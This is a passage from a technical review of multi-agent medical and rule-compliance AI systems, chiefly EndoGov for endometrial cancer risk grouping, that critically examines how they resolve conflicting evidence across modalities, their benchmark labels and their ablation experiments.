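The POLE rule matters most, because it has top priority and no limit on stage. ESGO leaves POLE-mutated tumours at stages III to IVA out of its risk groups for lack of data. Oaknin and colleagues write that stage III tumours might count as low-risk, but that there are no data on whether omitting further treatment is safe. EndoGov would return low risk for these patients with full confidence. Such patients are uncommon, but five of the 25 tumours in the *Clinicopathological analysis* were at stage III, and *Clinical and molecular heterogeneity in advanced-stage POLE-mutated endometrial carcinoma* describes 14 patients with stage III or IV disease, all with grade 3 tumours. EndoGov ought to take these cases off the hard path and refer them to a doctor.

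The printed MMRd rule would also put patients with stage III tumours of this subtype in a lower risk group than either guideline does. These tumours match both the MMRd rule (priority 3, high-intermediate) and the advanced-stage rule (priority 4, high), and the rule with the lower number takes precedence. This doesn't seem to have happened in the experiments, because other rules decided all 279 hard-path cases: the POLE rule decided 49, the p53 rule 166, the advanced-stage rule 54, and the rules for tissue type and stage IVB five each.

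The software seems to differ from the published table. The table lists seven hard rules and five soft ones, while the discussion section gives five hard and seven soft. Only five hard rules decided any cases, which matches the discussion section's count.

### Results on the 541 patients

EndoGov put 94.3% of the patients in the right group, with an AUC of 0.973. The best neural fusion model, TransMME, reached 90.4%, with an AUC of 0.908. EndoGov therefore made about 31 errors and TransMME about 52. Two other fusion models, MCAT and Porpoise, reached 89.3% and 88.6%, and models that used only slides or only molecular data did worse.

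Dai and colleagues also count violations, meaning decisions that contradict a high-priority rule for a patient to whom it applies. The violation rate was 0.93% for EndoGov and 6.4% for TransMME. EndoGov's two violations involved patients with abnormal p53, whom the software wrongly treated as exceptions under the rule for tumours that haven't grown into the muscle. Two violations among the stated 224 patients would be 0.89%. The published 0.93% fits a total of 215, the number of patients whose cases the POLE and p53 rules decided.

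A violation rate like EndoGov's depends on which patients are counted. The governance-layer rate covers only patients whose decisive finding, or trigger, reached the governance agent, so it measures whether that agent follows its rules. The end-to-end rate also counts patients who got the wrong risk group because the molecular agent missed their trigger. The end-to-end rate is the one that matters to patients, because unnecessary chemotherapy harms them whichever agent made the error.

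Dai and colleagues audited 212 patients with a POLE mutation or abnormal p53. The molecular agent detected the finding in 201 patients and missed it in 11. The governance agent followed the rule in all 201 detected cases, so the error rate at the governance layer was 0%. The soft path still assigned six of the 11 missed patients to the right group. The other five were misclassified, so the end-to-end error rate was 5/212, or 2.4%.

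The audit left out 12 borderline cases, including both of the earlier violations. Putting those cases back gives roughly 7 wrong decisions in 224, or 3%. This figure is a better comparison for TransMME's 6.4%, because a fusion model has no separate detection step and its missed mutations count as errors. EndoGov still does better, but by a factor of about two rather than seven.

Most of EndoGov's remaining errors came from the soft path and didn't involve triggers. The soft path misclassified 22 patients, all with no specific molecular profile. Sixteen were low-risk patients whom the system placed in a higher-risk group. No single finding settles these cases, and the priority rules don't help.

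### Where the reference answers came from

Accuracy on the atlas patients is only meaningful if the reference risk groups are right. Dai and colleagues present their test as the first benchmark for these four groups on this cohort, but they don't describe how patients were assigned to the groups. They mention that patients with a POLE mutation or abnormal p53 nearly all have the same label "after guideline mapping", which suggests that the labels come from applying the guidelines to each patient's data. If so, for many patients the hard path applies the same rule that produced the reference label. Measuring agreement is then a reasonable check that the software works, but it isn't evidence that the patients' cancers behaved as predicted.

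One of the paper's examples casts doubt on the labels in the other direction. Patient TCGA-AX-A05Z had a grade 2 tumour at stage IB, with no specific molecular profile and no vessel invasion. A fusion model returned intermediate risk. EndoGov returned high-intermediate, which Dai and colleagues count as correct because the tumour had grown deep into the muscle. But Oaknin and colleagues and ESGO both put a grade 2 endometrioid tumour with these features in the intermediate group, and so does EndoGov's own printed rule for this subtype at stage IB. If the tumour was endometrioid, the fusion model gave the guideline answer and was marked wrong. A single case can't show how common this is.

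The molecular results have a similar problem. Direct test results identified all 353 patients with a POLE mutation, MMRd or abnormal p53. The reference subtypes came from merged versions of the same fields, so a perfect score was more or less built in. (The audit that found 11 missed triggers presumably used other labels.)

This also changes what the comparison between the two detection routes means. Accuracy was 98.6% for patients with direct results and 85.2% for those on the RNA route, and Dai and colleagues attribute the gap to the lack of a DNA test. But if direct results identified everyone with one of the three named abnormalities, the RNA route received only patients with no specific profile, who are the hardest to classify anyway, and was never tested on POLE mutations. When Dai and colleagues used RNA matching alone, it identified the right subtype for only 9.1% of patients, which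 is worse than guessing at random among the four subtypes. A hospital without DNA testing could lose far more than 13 points of accuracy.

The number of POLE mutations is uncertain too. The 541-patient cohort has 48, but a largely overlapping group of 530 patients, with labels from a later atlas project, has 35. One possible reason is that not every POLE mutation is relevant to the disease. *TCGA Molecular Prognostic Groups* reports that more than 80% of the relevant mutations occur at five sites. Only about 39% of the other mutations in the same region of the gene are relevant, and 4% of those outside it. If the test field records any POLE mutation, the top-priority rule could label some patients low-risk because of a harmless variant.

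Survival data offer a check that doesn't depend on the labels. Among 537 patients with follow-up, the death rate roughly doubled with each step up in EndoGov's risk group (a hazard ratio of 2.01), so the groups are informative about outcomes. However, Dai and colleagues didn't run the same analysis for the fusion models, and the guidelines alone would probably separate patients in this way.

### The 95 patients from the second collection

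On CPTAC, EndoGov classified 80 of 95 patients correctly (84.2%), while the fusion and single-modality models scored between 21% and 31%. Dai and colleagues had trained those models on atlas data and didn't adapt them to CPTAC. They describe the comparison as a stress test, and it is hard to learn anything about fusion from it. A program that always answered "low" would have scored 54%, since 51 of the 95 patients were low-risk.

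The reference labels came from the same guidelines as the rules, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. The molecular agent got the subtype wrong for 20 patients, and all 15 wrong decisions were among them. The risk group was right for all 75 patients whose subtype was right. Labels and rules with a common source would produce this pattern.

The 15 errors involved patients with abnormal p53 whom the molecular agent had put in the group with no specific profile. Fourteen of them were high-risk, and the system placed them in too low a risk group. It therefore missed more than half of the 27 high-risk patients, and the likely harm to these women is too little treatment.

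This is the simplest form of propagation. One specialist made a mistake, and it became the decision because the governance agent had no matching hard rule. Keeping the specialists apart did not stop it, and sharing evidence between them might have helped. Oaknin and colleagues describe p53-abnormal tumours as mostly high-grade with very abnormal nuclei, and tumours with no specific profile as mostly low-grade. A report of a high-grade tumour would therefore have given the molecular agent evidence against its own result. Dai and colleagues instead suggest adding a cheap stain for p53, which would correct the error at its source while keeping the specialists apart.

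They also simulated abstention. If the system had released only hard-path decisions with a confidence of 1, it would have decided 17 of the 95 CPTAC cases, all correctly, and referred the other 78 to a doctor. In the atlas cohort, releasing only decisions based on direct test results would have covered about two thirds of patients at 98.6% accuracy. This second rule is safe, but it would refer nearly everyone with no specific profile, the group for whom a doctor would most want help.

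### What the control experiments vary

Dai and colleagues replaced the governance agent with several alternatives to find out which part of the design produces the gain. They write that every version used "identical specialist evidence" from the same 541 patients.

| What makes the decision | Accuracy | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 46.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o, with rules applied afterwards | 52.9% | 0% |
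| Rules and guideline table only | 80.0% | 0.93% |
| Rules, with logistic regression for the rest | 88.4% | 0% |
| EndoGov with Qwen2.5-72B | 79.1% | 0.93% |
| EndoGov with Llama-3.3-70B | 88.2% | 0.93% |
| EndoGov with GPT-4o | 94.3% | 0.93% |

The specialists worked separately in every row, so these figures measure the effect of governance, not of separation. They do show that separate reports don't prevent violations by themselves. GPT-4o received the specialist evidence without binding rules and broke the guideline for 17.3% of the patients with a trigger. The fusion models, which mixed everything together, broke it for 6.4% to 7.8%. The comparison slightly favors the fusion models because they, unlike GPT-4o, had been trained on this cohort. Still, a governance agent that has good separate reports but is free to use its own judgement can follow the outranked finding quite often.

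Adding rules after GPT-4o had decided removed every violation, including the kind that the full system committed twice. Accuracy stayed low because the rules don't cover the other patients, for whom GPT-4o was usually wrong. Dai and colleagues take this as evidence that governance works better inside the decision process than as a wrapper around it. But they wrapped a model that was right only 46% of the time, and didn't try wrapping TransMME, which committed about 14 violations. If a rule had corrected all of those, TransMME's accuracy would have risen from 90.4% to about 93%. That is within the margin of error of EndoGov's result (92.2% to 96.3%), and the wrapped model would need no separate specialists except whatever reads the molecular test.

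Logistic regression is a simple statistical method that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. Combined with the rules, it did as well as EndoGov with Llama and better than EndoGov with Qwen. Only EndoGov with GPT-4o beat it, by about six points. The language model can therefore improve results, but whether it does depends on the model. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, which could score quite differently, both alone and inside EndoGov.

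Retrieval also matters, although the results are hard to reconcile. When Dai and colleagues cut the governance agent's reference material down to the rules, accuracy fell to 64.1%, with no violations. Patients with no specific profile were affected most, with accuracy of 25.4%. Yet the version with only the rules and the guideline table, and no language model, reached 80.0%.

EndoGov may also have outperformed the fusion models because it had better inputs. Its molecular agent could read the test results directly, while the fusion models received numerical summaries of the molecular data. Dai and colleagues tried to even this out by giving the fusion models the subtype as an extra input, but left the training settings unchanged. TransMME's accuracy then fell from 90.4% to 46.1%, and MCAT's from 89.3% to 67.9%. TransMME would have stayed at 90.4% if it had ignored the new input, so a drop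 this large suggests a training problem rather than a limit of fusion.

Versions with a gate, which lets the network control how much it uses the extra input, recovered only to about 71%. But their violation rates fell from 7.8% to 3.3% for MCAT and from 7.1% to 1.4% for Porpoise. Models this inaccurate are weak evidence, but they suggest that giving a fusion model the test result prevents many of the violations, even without separate specialists or a rule.

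Dai and colleagues also inserted contradictory, high-risk pathology findings into the records of all 48 POLE-mutated patients, and no prediction changed. This doesn't show that separating the specialists stopped conflicting evidence from spreading. The priority rule alone would produce the same result even if the specialists had shared their reports, as long as the molecular agent kept copying the test result.

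False findings for patients on the soft path would have been more informative, because the governance agent has to weigh the evidence there. But the paper can't measure the effect of epistemic independence, because it has no condition in which the specialists share reports.

### Doctors' opinions and a newer guideline

Three gynaecological cancer specialists reviewed 20 of EndoGov's decisions, along with the specialist agents' reports and the rules behind each decision. Two of the reviewers work at Shenzhen People's Hospital, as do two of the paper's authors. All three gave the hard path 5 out of 5 for trustworthiness on cases with a POLE mutation or abnormal p53. They rated the soft path's explanations 4.0 for clarity and the system 4.3 for usefulness in preparing team meetings. Their main concern was that cases relying on RNA should carry a more prominent warning and always go to a person.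 They liked seeing which rule had decided a case and where the rule came from, a benefit of explicit rules and readable reports. They didn't review a competing system, so there are no scores to compare these with.

The EndoGov paper also uses the 2021 and 2022 versions of the guidelines, although Concin and colleagues published an update in August 2025, eight months before the paper. The update divides tumours with no specific molecular profile by grade and by whether they have oestrogen receptors. Under the new table, TCGA-D1-A17N would be low-risk if her tumour had the receptors, but high-risk if it lacked them and had begun to grow into the muscle. EndoGov has no field for oestrogen receptors, so its specialists would have to start reporting them before any rule could use that information. Dai and colleagues estimate that a guideline update takes three to five person-days and requires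 no retraining. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have published a revised version, and no independent group appears to have replicated the results.

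## Component tests in other systems that resolve conflicts

EndoGov settles conflicts with a priority list, and its specialists work separately in every test. Similar systems use numerical weights, automatic warnings or a language model's judgement, or leave the conflict unresolved. Most of their component tests vary the arbitration rule, the tools or the number of specialists, so they are weak evidence about the effect of separation. The exception is a system for referring hospital patients to the right department, where one test stops the agents from exchanging their reasoning.

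### Weighting the reports

*Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes HetMedAgent, a system for heart patients. Two small specialist models work in parallel. One reads the written report of an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart) and the other reads an image of an electrocardiogram (ECG). Each writes a short diagnosis. GPT-4o then uses both diagnoses, a weight for each, and the patient's history to predict whether the patient will be admitted to hospital with cardiovascular disease within 180 days, whether heart failure will be the reason, and whether the stay will last six days or more. The test set contains 613 cases from 514 patients.

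Each weight depends on the specialist's confidence and on how far it disagrees with the others. The confidence cᵢ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that specialist *i* gave to the words it wrote. To measure conflict, software turns each diagnosis into a list of numbers and takes the cosine similarity, sim, between the lists:

δᵢ = 1 − the average of (1 + sim(i, j)) / 2 over all other specialists j

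The conflict score δᵢ is 0 if the specialist's text matches all the others and rises towards 1 as they diverge. The weight is then

wᵢ = cᵢ(1 − δᵢ) / Σⱼ cⱼ(1 − δⱼ)

With only two specialists, the conflict score does not affect the weights. Similarity is the same in both directions, so both specialists get the same δ and it cancels out. Specialists with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 get weights of 0.6 and 0.4 whether they agree or contradict each other. The heart experiments therefore tested weighting by confidence alone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this confidence reflects certainty about wording rather than clinical correctness.

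With three or more specialists, the formula would give less weight to a report that disagrees with the majority. Suppose it weighted EndoGov's three reports on the POLE tumour, with equal confidence in each. If the pathology and clinical reports had a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0 to the molecular report, the conflict scores would be 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, and the weights would be 37%, 37% and 26%. The molecular report would count least, although it contained the decisive finding. Wang and colleagues list tests with more than two specialists as future work.

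Averaged over the three predictions, GPT-4o alone had an AUC of 0.671. Adding the echocardiogram specialist raised this to 0.752, adding the ECG specialist to 0.734, and adding both to 0.798. The trained specialists are therefore useful, but some of the gain may also come from extra evidence, because it isn't clear whether GPT-4o alone could read the raw scan report and ECG in this test.

Another test kept the specialists' reports fixed and changed only the weights in GPT-4o's prompt. The table gives the AUC for each prediction.

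| Weights in the prompt | Admission | Heart failure | Length of stay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated by the formula | 0.866 | 0.801 | 0.727 | 0.798 |
| None, so both reports count equally | 0.847 | 0.779 | 0.704 | 0.777 |
| Swapped between the specialists | 0.783 | 0.766 | 0.725 | 0.758 |

The calculated weights improved the average AUC by 2.1 points over equal treatment, and swapping them lowered it by 4 points. These comparisons isolate the arbitration rule's effect well, and it is much smaller than the 12.7 points from adding the specialists. Oddly, for length of stay, swapped weights did almost as well as the correct ones and better than no weights. Having any weights may have helped GPT-4o, or some of these small differences may be due to chance.

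### Flagging a disagreement

The gastrointestinal cancer system from Zhang and colleagues warns its coordinating agent when the endoscopy and radiology reports differ by more than one stage. The coordinating agent should then recommend a tissue test. The system doesn't weigh the two conflicting reports against each other. A one-stage difference triggers no warning, even if it would change the treatment.

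The three cancer specialists who scored the reports didn't know which system had written them. Switching off conflict detection lowered the composite score from 4.60 to 4.35 and the reasoning score from 4.65 to 4.28. Conflict detection therefore accounts for at most about 0.25 of the 0.84-point advantage over the single model (3.76), unless it interacts with other parts of the system. Removing it lowered the composite score about as much as removing the laboratory agent (4.32), and much less than removing the radiology agent (3.88) or the agent that reads the patient's notes (3.65).

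Even the 0.25 points may not come from handling the staging conflict. The same module checks treatments against the patient's laboratory values, and the test switched off both functions. The reviewers noticed that the reports became less safe as well as less coherent, and a dangerous drug recommendation could lower a score more than an unmentioned staging discrepancy. (In the published algorithm, the treatment check runs before the coordinating agent has written a treatment plan, so it is unclear which treatments it checks.)

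Zhang and colleagues also report that the system recommended further tests in ambiguous cases much more often than the single model did, and that doctors who reviewed these cases considered the caution appropriate. They give no counts, so readers can't tell how many of the 500 test cases triggered a staging warning, or how often the system asked for a test that a patient didn't need.

The specialists' training also weakens the separation. Hospital records usually contain the medical team's final conclusion but not each specialist's reasoning, so Zhang and colleagues had a language model break the final reports down into a summary for each modality and used these as training examples. But the medical team had seen all the evidence before it reached its conclusion, so a radiology agent trained on these summaries may have learned to describe scans in a way that fits what the endoscopy showed.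 The agent receives only its own evidence for a new case, but it may report fewer conflicts than a radiologist who had never heard the team's conclusion.

### Letting a model decide

*Towards Reliable Fetal Ultrasound Interpretation with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes FetUSAgents, a system that answers multiple-choice questions about ultrasound images of unborn babies. Five "voter" agents look at the same image and answer separately. They all run on GPT-5.1 but have different instructions, such as to concentrate on anatomy or to rule out unlikely options first. Meanwhile, other agents run specialised image programs that identify the view or take measurements. An arbiter agent, also a language model, reads the votes, the program results and passages from clinical guidelines, and picks the answer.

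The full benchmark has 3,205 questions in ten tasks. Hu and colleagues ran their component tests on three of these tasks:

| Version | Angle of progression (64 questions) | Type of view (233) | Head circumference (75) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 71.9% | 93.1% | 100% | 88.3% |
| Majority vote instead of the arbiter | 67.2% | 82.8% | 74.7% | 74.9% |
| Arbiter with only one image program | 40.6% | 88.8% | 100% | 76.5% |

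Replacing the arbiter with a majority vote cut the average accuracy from 0.8834 to 0.7490. The voters don't receive the image programs' results, so this change removed the measurements as well as the arbiter, and the drop alone doesn't show that a model should arbitrate. For head circumference, a single program was enough for a perfect score, so the 25-point loss there probably came from losing the measurement. A fairer test would replace the arbiter with a simple rule that has the same information, such as following the program whenever it returns a result and taking a majority vote otherwise.

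In the version with one program, the arbiter did worse than the voters alone on questions about the angle of progression, which measures how far the baby's head has descended during labour. The arbiter got 40.6% of these two-option questions right, which is worse than guessing, while the voters alone got 67.2%. If the voters answered the same way in both tests, the arbiter often let a poor measurement outweigh better votes, so the error spread through the governance agent even though the voters were kept apart.

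GPT-5.1 on its own got only 38.7% of the head circumference questions right, but a vote among five copies of it with different instructions got 74.7%. The instructions alone seem unlikely to double a model's accuracy, so the voters may have had help that the published description doesn't mention. In any case, the voters all judge the same image, so the test is about arbitration between opinions and measurements, not separate judgement of different modalities.

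### Leaving the conflict open

A system can also record a disagreement and let it stand. Shan et al. compare several ways of merging reports on software vulnerabilities, one of which does this. Three language models (Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi) read the same security advisory and fill in a form with five fields. A field can contain a definite value, "unknown" or "conflicting". After a merging rule has combined the three forms, a program works through every possible way of filling in the unresolved fields and looks up the action that a written policy prescribes for each. If s is the merged form, C(s) the set of ways to complete it and π the policy, the possible actions are

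Act(s) = {π(c) : c in C(s)}

The program acts only if this set contains a single action. Otherwise it abstains.

If two reports gave different grades for an early-stage POLE tumour, this program could decide without settling the grade, because every completion would lead to low risk. If they gave different stages, even I and II, it would abstain, because it lets a conflicting field take any possible value. That includes stage III, for which the European guidelines give no firm advice.

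In one of the security cases, two models labeled an exploit "confirmed" and the third labeled it "unknown". A majority vote gave "confirmed", and the policy called for an immediate patch. The rule that keeps disagreement open produced "conflicting" instead. The policy allowed three different actions, depending on the true value, and the program abstained, which was the reference answer.

Shan et al. recorded the three models' forms for 36 cases and replayed them under each merging rule. The system should have abstained in 12 cases and acted in the other 24. Coverage is the share of those 24 in which it acted. The last column follows from the published accuracy figures.

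| Merging rule | Acted when it should have abstained (of 12) | Acted in the other cases (of 24) | Coverage | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every disagreement open | 0 | 17 | 0.708 | 17 |
| Majority vote on each field | 1 | 20 | 0.833 | 19 |
| Use only Qwen's form | 3 | 19 | 0.792 | 18 |
| Let a definite value override "unknown" | 6 | 21 | 0.875 | 20 |

Another rule, which kept the last form to arrive, acted wrongly in two to four of the 12 cases, depending on the order of arrival.

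The majority vote led to two wrong actions, one when it should have abstained and one when it should have done something else. Keeping disagreements open avoided both but also lost two correct actions. That may be worthwhile when a wrong action has serious consequences, but the evidence is only a handful of cases. In the 12 cases that called for abstention, the two methods differed on only one, and Shan et al. report a p-value of 1.0, so the data give no statistical support for a difference. They also prove that a rule which keeps more disagreement open can never authorise more actions, so lower coverage was to be expected. The perfect safety score is also less impressive than it looks, because the same policy determined both the program's actions and the reference answers.

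This is nevertheless the cleanest test of an arbitration rule among these systems, because nothing else changed. It is less useful as a guide to specialist agents because all three models read the same document, so "unknown" means that a model checked for the information and found nothing. In a system with one specialist per modality, "unknown" would usually mean that the specialist never had the relevant evidence. EndoGov's pathology agent can't detect a POLE mutation, so the cautious rule, applied literally, would mark the molecular agent's finding as conflicting for every patient. Letting a definite value override "unknown" would fix this, but that rule made the most errors in the security cases. A designer would need separate labels for "checked and found nothing" and "did not check".

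Another experiment, with 24 different cases, bears on whether code or a language model should apply the rules. Kimi chose the right action in 24.2% of runs when it had the completed form but no policy. With the policy in its prompt, it was right every time, as was a program that applied the policy directly. These results suggest that the improvement came from having the policy, at least for cases this simple, although the abstract attributes it to running the policy as code instead of asking a language model to apply it.

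### Asking another question

Some conflicts disappear when an agent examines the evidence again. *Confidence-Aware Multi-Agent Orchestration for Evaluating Multimodal Rule Compliance*, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, describes an Amazon system that checks whether product packaging follows 38 rules. The work was presented at a workshop of the KDD data-mining conference in August 2026. A text agent reads the catalogue entry and an image agent examines photographs. The image agent first describes what it sees, and a separate step then judges the description against the rule, so that knowing the rule is less likely to influence the description.

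If the two agents agree, the orchestrator (the governance agent) accepts their answer. If they disagree and one is highly confident about a feature that its modality usually shows best, the orchestrator follows that agent. Otherwise, it writes a question about the disputed point and sends it to the agent better placed to answer. This can continue for several rounds, up to a fixed limit.

In one example, the catalogue had no information about a box's seal, so the text agent returned "uncertain". The image agent saw a locking tab and no gap along the top, and returned "pass" with medium confidence. The orchestrator asked whether all the edges were sealed, not just the top. On a second look, the image agent found that the photographs didn't show the bottom or the front, and changed its answer to "uncertain". The system left the rule undecided.

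This exchange corrected an overconfident reading, a benefit that complete separation would lose. The image agent never read the text agent's report, but the question came from comparing the two reports and hinted that something might be wrong. In other cases, such a hint could lead an agent to abandon a correct answer.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 216 products. When a language model simply combined the two agents' reports, 75.9% of the decisions were correct, compared with 89.8% for the full system. Both versions have separate agents, so the gain of 13.9 percentage points comes from what the orchestrator adds. It adds rules about which agent to trust, follow-up questions and extra computation for further rounds. Testing a version with the trust rules but no questions would help to separate their effects.

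Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The paper reports the 13.9-point gain as a gain in F1, which combines precision (the share of positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of actual positives that the system finds). But the F1 scores in its results, 0.823 and 0.925, differ by 10.2 points. The paper also describes the sample as 100 eligible and 116 ineligible products, but the precision, recall and accuracy for all five systems are consistent only if about 145 products were eligible. In that case, calling every product eligible would be right 67% of the time. A single model that read the text and photographs together scored 61.1%, so it is a weak baseline. The scores also count every product as either eligible or ineligible, so they don't show how often the full system was left uncertain.

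### Keeping track of the evidence

*DentAgent* (Meng, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a system for dental diagnosis, records why its agents disagree. Its five specialists handle clinical text, panoramic X-rays, photographs of the mouth, side-view X-rays of the skull and 3D scans of the teeth. The system posts each finding to a shared "blackboard" with its location, the specialist and tool that produced it, its quality and its limitations. It then marks each question as covered, partially covered, conflicting or uncovered.

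DentAgent also records whether findings on the same question support each other, complement each other, conflict or are redundant. A finding is redundant if it repeats an observation already on the board, and marking it as such helps prevent the same evidence from being counted twice. When findings conflict, DentAgent gives one more weight only if it addresses the question more directly and reliably. It does not count votes. If there is no good reason to prefer either finding, the conflict stays on the board, and the orchestrator can ask for more analysis.

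Specialists that work in the same round see the blackboard as it stood at the end of the previous round. It is empty at first, so their first judgements don't depend on one another. In later rounds, reading the board allows specialists to correct their mistakes, but it could also lead them to abandon a correct finding.

DentAgent can report an unresolved conflict to the user if the required answer format allows it, but it has to choose an answer if the task requires a label from a fixed list. Meng and colleagues report that DentAgent beat senior dental specialists by 17.3 percentage points on a test in which a patient could have several diagnoses. That result is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the conflict rules contributed.

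### Referring the conflict to a doctor

Abstention is only useful if a system refers the right cases. HetMedAgent scores each case's uncertainty as the average of three quantities: one minus the higher of the two confidences, the mean conflict score, and a measure of how poorly the steps of GPT-4o's reasoning connect. It refers cases that score above a threshold to a doctor. The threshold starts at 0.5, falls by 0.001 whenever the doctor changes the decision and rises by 0.001 whenever the doctor accepts it. The experiments used the correct answers in place of a doctor's decisions, but a real doctor would sometimes be wrong.

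The system referred 97 of the 613 cases (15.8%). Its F1 score for predicting hospital admission would have been 0.844 if it had decided every case itself. The score was 0.890 on the cases it kept and 0.543 on those it referred, so the system was referring hard cases.

Wang and colleagues then removed the parts of the uncertainty score one at a time. Without the conflict score, F1 on the cases the system kept fell to 0.850, close to the result with no referrals at all. Conflict between the specialists was therefore useful for deciding when to refer a case to a doctor, even though it had no effect on the weights. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the system also referred fewer cases without the conflict score (81 instead of 97). Referring the same number of cases under both scores would show how much of the difference comes from better selection of cases.

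Checking for conflict between agents won't find every case that needs a doctor. Shan et al. point out that keeping disagreement open doesn't help when all the agents make the same mistake. Conflict may also be absent when a system has only one specialist per modality. In EndoGov, only the molecular agent reports on p53, so if it misses an abnormal result, there may be no conflict to notice. A referral rule for such a system also needs to consider how reliable each finding is, as EndoGov's reviewers suggested when they asked for a doctor to see every case that relied on RNA.

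### Agents that exchange their reasoning and agents that don't

The most direct evidence on judging each modality separately comes from *Evidence, Logic, and Compliance* (Peng, Cai and colleagues, 2026). Its system, MASGR, chooses a hospital department for a patient. Four specialist agents read the outpatient notes, laboratory tests, radiology reports and pathology reports. Each draws a graph that links the patient's findings to a recommended department. The agents then read one another's graphs and revise their own, usually for three rounds. An expert agent compares the revised graphs with a knowledge base about the departments and chooses the department.

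During the exchange, the agents can add four kinds of link. A "cascade" link means one finding leads to another. A "syndrome" link joins findings that support the same conclusion, an "exclusion" link marks a finding that contradicts a conclusion, and a "context" link means one finding matters only when another is present. The agents would need something like an exclusion or context link for the POLE mutation, because it changes what a high tumour grade means.

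The data are records of 952 patients from one hospital. For each patient, the system chooses from four departments, of which one or more received the patient and the rest were picked at random. Many of the wrong options are probably easy to rule out. All the results below use the language model DeepSeek-V3. Peng and colleagues report some of them only as a drop from the full system's result, so those figures are approximate.

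| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| Single model | 88.0% |
| Single model, told to reason step by step | 90.0% |
| Separate agents, graphs merged without any exchange | about 89.2% |
| Agents exchange plain text instead of graphs | about 90.2% |
| Agents exchange graphs, but without cascade links | 90.6% |
| Agents exchange graphs, but without the knowledge base | about 93.0% |
| Agents exchange graphs, but without the expert agent | 93.1% |
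| Full system | 95.3% |

Stopping the exchange lowered F1 by 6.1 points. The separate agents then did barely better than a single model that read everything, slightly worse than a single model told to reason step by step, and worse than agents that exchanged graphs but had no expert agent to arbitrate. On this task, dividing up the evidence helped very little unless the agents could read one another's work, which is the opposite of what the argument for epistemic independence would suggest.

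The variant doesn't test separation alone, however, because three other things changed with it. The first is the amount of computation. With three rounds of revision, each of the four agents produces three more graphs, or 12 extra outputs per patient. The separate agents had no chance to reread their own evidence, so some of the 6.1 points may come from reconsidering that evidence rather than from reading other agents' graphs. In the full system, performance rose from one round to three and then levelled off or fell slightly, which would fit either explanation.

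The agents also lost the links between modalities, which they build during the exchange. When Peng and colleagues removed only the cascade links and kept the exchange, F1 fell by 4.7 points, which is most of the drop seen with separate agents. The governance agent could perhaps have drawn these links from the four separate graphs. If that worked as well, the benefit would come from connecting the findings, and the specialists could still judge their own evidence separately.

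The third change is that, without the exchange, the expert agent receives four unconnected graphs instead of a joint one. It still gets the patient's full record, unlike a governance agent that sees only reports, so missing evidence can't explain the drop. The expert agent seems to have connected the findings poorly on its own.

A better test would give the separate agents three rounds to reread their own evidence, and would have the expert agent or another program link the modalities in both versions. It would also report results for conflicting cases separately. Peng and colleagues give only overall scores, and cascade links, which contributed more than any other type, connect findings into a causal story rather than resolve a contradiction. Much of the gain from exchange may therefore come from patients whose findings complement each other. Exchange could still do harm in the rarer cases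 where one decisive finding contradicts the rest.

The paper includes a case of roughly this kind. A tissue sample from a patient with a cough and fever showed signs of inflammation, but also cells with a "hobnail" shape that pointed to cancer. The correct department was oncology, but MASGR and the three comparison systems all chose lung medicine. Peng and colleagues attribute the mistake to a lack of specialist knowledge about these cells. The pathology agent may also have recognised the warning sign and then dropped it after reading three reports that fitted an infection. Comparing the agent's first graph with its last would show which happened, but the published example includes only the final result.

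## How a single model handles conflicting modalities

The argument for separate specialists depends on the assumption that when a single model receives all the evidence, one modality overrides another. Researchers test this by giving a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) a picture and a text that contradict each other, and recording which one its answer follows.

*Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, uses a dataset called CLEVR-CONFLICT to test how models handle conflicts between images and text. LLaVA-v1.6 followed the image in 9.2% of conflicts and Qwen2.5-VL in 80.7%. A doctor would have to worry about mistaken notes when using LLaVA-v1.6 and misleading scans when using Qwen2.5-VL.

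Instructions don't reliably remove a model's preference for one modality. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired pictures with wrong captions, such as a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat", and told each model whether to report the picture or the caption. Models often favoured one modality anyway, and different models favoured different ones. The preference also depends on the task. *Mixed Signals* (2025) measures bias as the percentage of answers that follow the image minus the percentage that follow the text. This bias ranged from +56.8 to −85.1 points, and models moved towards the image as the questions became more complex.

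### Strong evidence or a biased reader

A model that follows the text may simply have better evidence there. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tried to separate the two explanations in four small open models. They blurred the images and replaced words in the texts, and measured each model's preference as the logarithm of the odds of the text's answer over the image's. On this scale, pieces of evidence add instead of multiplying:

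preference = prior + β_T × text evidence + β_V × image evidence

Barua and colleagues measured the prior with neither source present, and each kind of evidence with only that source present. The weights β_T and β_V capture bias. If both are 1, the formula is Bayes' rule for independent findings. They fitted the weights to cases with at most one damaged input, then predicted the preferences when both were damaged. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three models and 69% in the fourth.

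With undamaged inputs, the text evidence was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence, probably because the text contains an explicit answer. Two of the models gave the image more weight but could still favour the text because its evidence was stronger. For example, suppose the text evidence is 3 with a weight of 0.6, the image evidence is −1.5 with a weight of 1, and the prior is 0. The preference is then (0.6 × 3) − (1 × 1.5) = 0.3, which favours the text. Separate agents wouldn't necessarily change this result, because a governance agent that weighed their reports correctly would also follow the stronger one.

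Barua and colleagues also let the effect of one modality depend on the other, which barely improved the predictions. That is a little discouraging for fusion, whose main theoretical advantage is that a single model can account for how a POLE mutation changes the meaning of a slide. But their questions were about things like the colour of the sky, where neither source changes the meaning of the other. A model that just adds up the evidence on such questions could still use a tumour's mutations to interpret its slide.

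### Where the choice happens inside the model

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between positions in the input, and a small network called an MLP transforms the information at each position. Researchers can replace a component's output and see whether the answer changes.

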